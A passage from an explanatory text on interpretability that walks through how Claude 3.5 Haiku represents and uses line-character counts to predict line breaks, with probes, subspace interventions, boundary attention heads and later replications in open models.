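Asking people to recognise the pattern in new images is a stricter test than asking whether a label sounds right. But a label can be accurate even if another training run would not produce the feature it describes. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation for each atom and scored how well it predicted when the atom was active. The explanation for one atom, which responded to definite articles and similar words in legal text, scored 0.91, although the atom's closest partner under another seed responded to punctuation and short connecting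 words.

When a concept lies on a manifold, coherence ratings based on top images favour local detectors over smooth coordinates. Suppose the units represent the orientation $\theta$ of a curve in an image. A local detector's top images all show nearly the same orientation, so it looks coherent. The coordinate $\cos\theta$ has similar top images, but they show only one end of its range, and it has a value for every orientation. The top images for $\cos 2\theta$ come from two opposite orientations, so people may judge it to be a mixture even though it is a regular coordinate.

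Human coherence ratings don't distinguish one tiling from another, since turning ten evenly spaced detectors by 18° leaves them just as coherent. People who rate atoms one at a time also never see what the atoms have in common, the same problem as with the labels on Goodfire's rhyme curve. A fairer test for a manifold would show people examples from several positions along it and ask them where a new example belongs.

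## Worked case: how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, counts the characters so far in a line of text. In their study of line breaks, first published in October 2025, they describe this count in four different bases and work out what the model does with it. The case shows what each basis is good for and how starting with the wrong one can mislead a researcher.

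### The task and a misleading probe

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to detect when a line is about to end. It receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths or the width of the line, so it has to count the characters since the last newline, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word still fits.

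In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the lines have at most 50 characters. The last line reaches 42 characters with the word "called", and the next word should be "aluminum". With its space and full stop, this word needs ten characters, but only eight are left. Haiku correctly predicts a newline with a probability of 0.79.

To test Haiku, the researchers removed the newlines from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, always breaking between words. At every width, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

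Haiku doesn't store the character count along a straight line, but a linear probe can still predict the count well. On the residual stream after layer 1 (the second layer, since the numbering starts at 0), such a probe reaches an $R^2$ of 0.985. If every width contributes equally many tokens, this corresponds to a typical error of about four characters.

For example, suppose the count determines both the height and the angle of a point on a helix with a radius of 1 and a total height of 1. A linear probe can recover the height exactly, so its $R^2$ is 1. But if the helix makes a whole number of turns, the height accounts for only about 8% of the variance, and the rest is in the two directions perpendicular to the axis. Steering along the probe's direction would change the height but not the angle, which generally gives a point that corresponds to no count.

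### Four descriptions of the count

Gurnee and colleagues found that the character count lies on a curve that bends through several dimensions. They described it in four ways, which differ in how to read the count from an activation and in what each description made easier.

| Description | How to read the count | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dictionary features | From which features are active, and how strongly | Finding out what to study |
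| Six-dimensional subspace | From the activation's projection onto the subspace | Interventions |
| Curve inside the subspace | From the nearest point on the curve | Understanding how the model builds and compares counts |
| 150 logistic probes | From the probabilities that the probes give to the counts 1 to 150 | Analysing the weights of attention heads |

The features came from a 10-million-feature crosscoder. Two were active on the word "called" in the example, one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for 45 to 65. To find the rest, the researchers computed every feature's average activity at each count and looked for those whose average varied strongly and smoothly with the count. This gave ten features, and at most counts about two of them are active. The features cover wider ranges at higher counts, which resembles the way people and animals distinguish large numbers less finely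 than small ones.

To find the subspace, the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. The first six components explain 95% of the variance. The averages look like a helix when plotted on the first three components, and form a more complicated twist on the next three. Sines and cosines do almost as well as PCA, explaining at most 10% less variance with the same number of components, but they don't account for the gradual widening at higher counts.

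When the researchers reconstructed the activations from the ten features alone, the averages followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' own directions. Ten features can describe 150 values because the model's activation at any count is close to a mixture of two or three neighbouring features. The researchers read the distance from the origin as the model's confidence in its estimate.

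Despite their number, the probes' predictions are typically off by five characters, no better than the rough estimate above for the single linear probe. But the probes provide a separate vector for every count, and a researcher can multiply these vectors by a head's weight matrices to see what the head does with each count.

Using six dimensions for a single number lets a model place the counts on a curve that bends through them, which keeps all the vectors at similar lengths and still separates neighbouring counts, though it also produces the ringing derived earlier. If the counts were evenly spaced on a ray from the origin, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Shortening the vectors would bring neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart, and the normalisation steps in a transformer make the problem worse. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction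 would take 150 dimensions.

### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether Haiku uses this subspace, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activation's leading components in it at one early layer and compared the effect with that of removing random subspaces of the same size. Removing the count had a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token was a newline.

Removing a subspace can give misleading results if other features share it, because they would be damaged too. The researchers think such overlap is less likely here, since the count is active on nearly every token and would constantly interfere with anything stored in the same directions. The specific effect on newlines supports this view.

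They then replaced one count with another. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$, the edit to the example prompt is

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

This changes the count but nothing else about the token. They made the edit at three neighbouring early layers and on the last two tokens, setting the count for the second-to-last token six characters lower to keep the two consistent. Editing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

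This is the strongest evidence that the subspace carries the count. Like steering between weekdays, it doesn't favour one basis over another. The reasons to prefer the curve come from the next steps of the computation.

### Rotating one curve onto another

Haiku has to compare the current count with the width of the line. Newline tokens carry the width, because they have their own features for the length of the line they end. These widths also lie on a curve.

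Attention heads compare the character count with the line width. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and it attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest inner product with the query. Gurnee and colleagues found heads, which they call boundary heads, that rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads attend to the previous newline when the end of the line is near.

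A flat circle is enough to show how this works. Suppose the count $i$ lies at the angle $\omega i$ and the width $k$ at the angle $\omega k$. If the head's weights turn the count forward by $\omega\epsilon$, the inner product of query and key is

$$\cos\big(\omega(i+\epsilon-k)\big).$$

The inner product is largest when $k - i = \epsilon$, whatever the line width. With $\epsilon = 8$, the head responds most strongly to a count of 42 in a line of 50 and to a count of 92 in a line of 100. But the peak is broad. At 2° per character, the inner product is still 0.44 when 40 characters are left. The extra dimensions of the real curve allow a narrower peak.

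If the count $i$ and the width $k$ were plain numbers, each represented in one dimension, their inner product would not determine how many characters are left in the line. It would be a multiple of $i \times k$, which is 2,100 both for a count of 42 in a line of 50, with eight characters left, and for a count of 30 in a line of 70, with 40 left.

To check that real heads work this way, Gurnee and colleagues passed the count probes through a boundary head's query weights and the width probes through its key weights. In the residual stream, the two sets of probes are only weakly aligned, with a highest cosine of about 0.25, for equal counts and widths. In the head's own space, the highest cosine is almost 1, and each count aligns best with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no pattern, so the alignment comes from this head's weights.

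Only some rippled curves can slide along themselves in this way. The researchers simulated points on a sphere that attract their neighbours and repel all other points, and the resulting curves ripple and ring much like Haiku's. But generally no matrix moves every point forward along such a curve. A matrix can do this when the coordinates are waves, as the earlier calculation with rotated pairs showed, and it can do so at least approximately for Haiku's curve. The existence of such a matrix is better evidence for a wave-like code than a wavy PCA plot is.

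A single boundary head still leaves an ambiguity, because its output can be similar on either side of its peak. One head, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads in the same layer, each with a different offset, together resolve this ambiguity. Each head's output varies mostly along one direction, but their sum traces a curve in two dimensions, with the numbers of remaining characters evenly spaced along it. Two principal components capture 92% of the curve's variance. Gurnee and colleagues repeated both interventions in the plane of these components, with similar results. Removing the plane had a large effect only before newlines, and replacing one number of remaining characters with another changed the prediction.

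The researchers also used the geometry to predict, after finding the first boundary head, that there had to be others, because one head's nearly straight output could not produce a curve. They then found the others. This is a modest success for the geometric description, since a list of features would have suggested these heads less directly.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

Late in the model, Haiku combines the number of remaining characters with the length of the predicted next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations about 90% of the way through the model for each number of remaining characters $i$ and each next-token length $j$. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and their curves bend only moderately. They also span a much smaller range than the character count, which may be why fewer dimensions are enough.

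In an idealised version, $i$ is the first coordinate of a plane and $j$ is the second. The word is too long when $j > i$, so the diagonal $j = i$ separates the cases where the model should break the line from those where it shouldn't. The "aluminum" example is the point $(8, 10)$, on the side where the model should break the line. A later layer can make this decision with just a weighted sum of the two coordinates, so the decision is linear even though the count is not one-dimensional.

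The researchers applied the separating plane from the averages to real text, where it achieved an AUC of 0.91. If we randomly pick one token that is followed by a newline and one that isn't, the plane ranks the first one higher 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from using only three dimensions, and others occur because Haiku can't always predict the next word.

This simple account is incomplete. If Haiku applied the rule to every possible next word, it would shift the probability of all the words that are too long to the newline and leave the relative probabilities of the other words unchanged. The researchers compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines, and the two differed more than this would explain. They also expect that another mechanism is involved for words made of several tokens.

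### How the model builds the count

The count comes mostly from attention heads in the first two layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention affects the count four times as much as the MLPs do. Five heads in layer 0 are enough to predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from both layers reach 0.97.

Each of these heads roughly estimates the character count by attending to the last newline. One head in layer 0 attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the preceding tokens. While it attends to the newline, the line must still be short, so the head's output favours counts of 5 to 20. Once the head no longer attends to the newline at all, the line has at least about eight tokens, which suggests a count of 40 at about five characters per token. The head then adjusts its estimate down if the tokens it attends to are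 short and up if they are long.

Other heads shift attention away from the newline earlier or later. In layer 0, each head's output lies almost on a ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. The heads in layer 1 repeat the procedure, using this first estimate to produce a more precise one.

Some of the counting heads also respond to the characters "@@". In a git diff, a file that lists changes to code, "@@" marks the start of a section, so it makes sense to count from there instead of from the newline. To test this account, Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example, where it has no such meaning. The insertion split the heads' attention between the newline and the marker and disrupted the prediction of a newline.

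They also tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that had a large effect were mostly associated with code, and strings that diverted the heads' attention more tended to lower the newline's probability more. The experiment supports the account of how the heads count, but it doesn't determine which basis to use for the result.

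### The same steps as interacting features

All of this can also be described without curves. An attribution graph traces how features excite or inhibit each other on one prompt. In the graph for "aluminum", features for the current count and features for the width of the previous line activate features for an approaching boundary, which respond to the remaining space regardless of which word comes next. These boundary features and a feature for saying "aluminum" activate a feature that predicts a break, which raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features do the opposite when a word just fits.

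Described in terms of features, the rotation is a table of weights between pairs of features. In a boundary head, the strongest pair linked a feature for counts of 35 to 50 with one for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters. If ten features covered the count and another ten the width, a full description of one head would need 100 weights, while the geometric description needs two curves and an offset.

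This extra burden is the complexity tax. Gurnee and colleagues still consider it a substantial achievement that a dictionary can automatically find a true description of the computation. They regard the features and the curve as two views of the same object, equivalent apart from reconstruction error.

The equivalence is not quite complete. As described earlier, some features respond to combinations of count and line width, but the curve averages over all widths, so it can't show these differences. The single offset for each head is also an average over many counts. The geometric description is simple partly because it omits these details, which is reasonable as long as they don't matter for the question being asked.

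Before taking the geometric view, the researchers tried to understand the behaviour with probes and patching, and made little progress. They were training one-dimensional regression probes, some of which targeted a mixture of token position and line width that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They had not thought to distinguish the character count from the line width, and didn't expect the width to appear only on newline tokens.

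The attribution graph showed which variables to look for and where, but the features were still hard to interpret from examples of text. Dozens of them seemed to be vaguely about newlines, and their roles became clear only when the researchers measured their activity on the synthetic data. Several counting features were often active together at different strengths, which suggested that each covered part of a curve. The researchers constructed the curve only after finding this pattern, and used it to simplify the explanation.

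This order matters when choosing a basis, because the probe with an $R^2$ of 0.985 is easy to train once we know that the relevant variable is the number of characters since the last newline.

### Limits and attempts at replication

Gurnee and colleagues call their study "an existence proof more than a general recipe". The geometric approach took a lot of time and required counts that a program can label. For the steps that involve meaning, such as predicting the word "aluminum", they relied entirely on features. They chose a task the model does very well, which may have made the mechanism unusually clean. They leave open how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, and how it handles uncertainty or documents whose width changes.

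They ask for methods that find such curves without labels. Goodfire later tried this by searching for groups of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, but that work doesn't explain what the model computes with the manifolds the search finds.

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for similar structure in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes a partial replication with 1,000 web documents, all wrapped to 150 characters. Gemma-2 models predicted 71–78% of the line breaks correctly, and the much smaller Pythia-410m reached 64%. GPT-2 models stayed below 20% at every size, so the ability doesn't depend on size alone. The researchers suspect the training data explain the difference.

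In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, linear probes predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.79 to 0.87. The average activations formed smooth curves, with three components capturing 94–97% of the variance, compared with six components in Haiku. SAEs were available for two of these models, and in both the researchers found features that peaked at counts spread over almost the whole line. The curve and the features along it therefore seem to be common, at least in models that can do the task.

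But because the replication uses only one line width, the number of remaining characters is always about 150 minus the count, and the probes can't distinguish the two. This may be one reason why the probes worked best in layers 3 to 18, later than in Haiku. T-Tech also reports that Llama's curve turns by about 1.94° per character, and relates this to the clock-like codes for addition. Over a whole line, the turns add up to about 290°. However, the exponential model of similarity from the section on Fourier modes has no clock-like code, and its first two components still turn through about 250° when similarity declines at the same rate as in the example there. The rotation is therefore weak evidence for a periodic code. The replication includes no interventions and doesn't test whether attention heads rotate the curve.

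Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for the same geometry in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B for other ordered quantities, including bracket nesting depth, code indentation and number size. For brackets, one component held over 90% of the variance of the averages, which they interpret as a one-dimensional manifold. But a single outlier is enough to produce one dominant component, and in Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 had its own direction while depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. Indentation took two or three components in the Gemma models, and number size took four or five without any clear order.

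They also measured how much each attention head "twists" a manifold, using the correlation between the distances among the averages before and after the head's query weights are applied. For indentation, Qwen3-4B had much higher scores than the Gemma models, and its strongest heads kept the levels roughly in order. For the size of numbers, its scores were also high, but the order was lost. This measure doesn't test the mechanism in Haiku, because a pure rotation leaves distances unchanged and would have a twist score of zero. Finding a boundary head would require checking whether the head aligns two different curves at an offset.

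Finally, Bassi and Tomar replaced the three leading directions of each manifold with those from a token with a different value. For indentation in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered a probe's accuracy from 95% to 28%, while replacing random directions had almost no effect. The experiment shows which directions the probe relies on but, as Bassi and Tomar point out, it doesn't test whether the model's own predictions depend on them.
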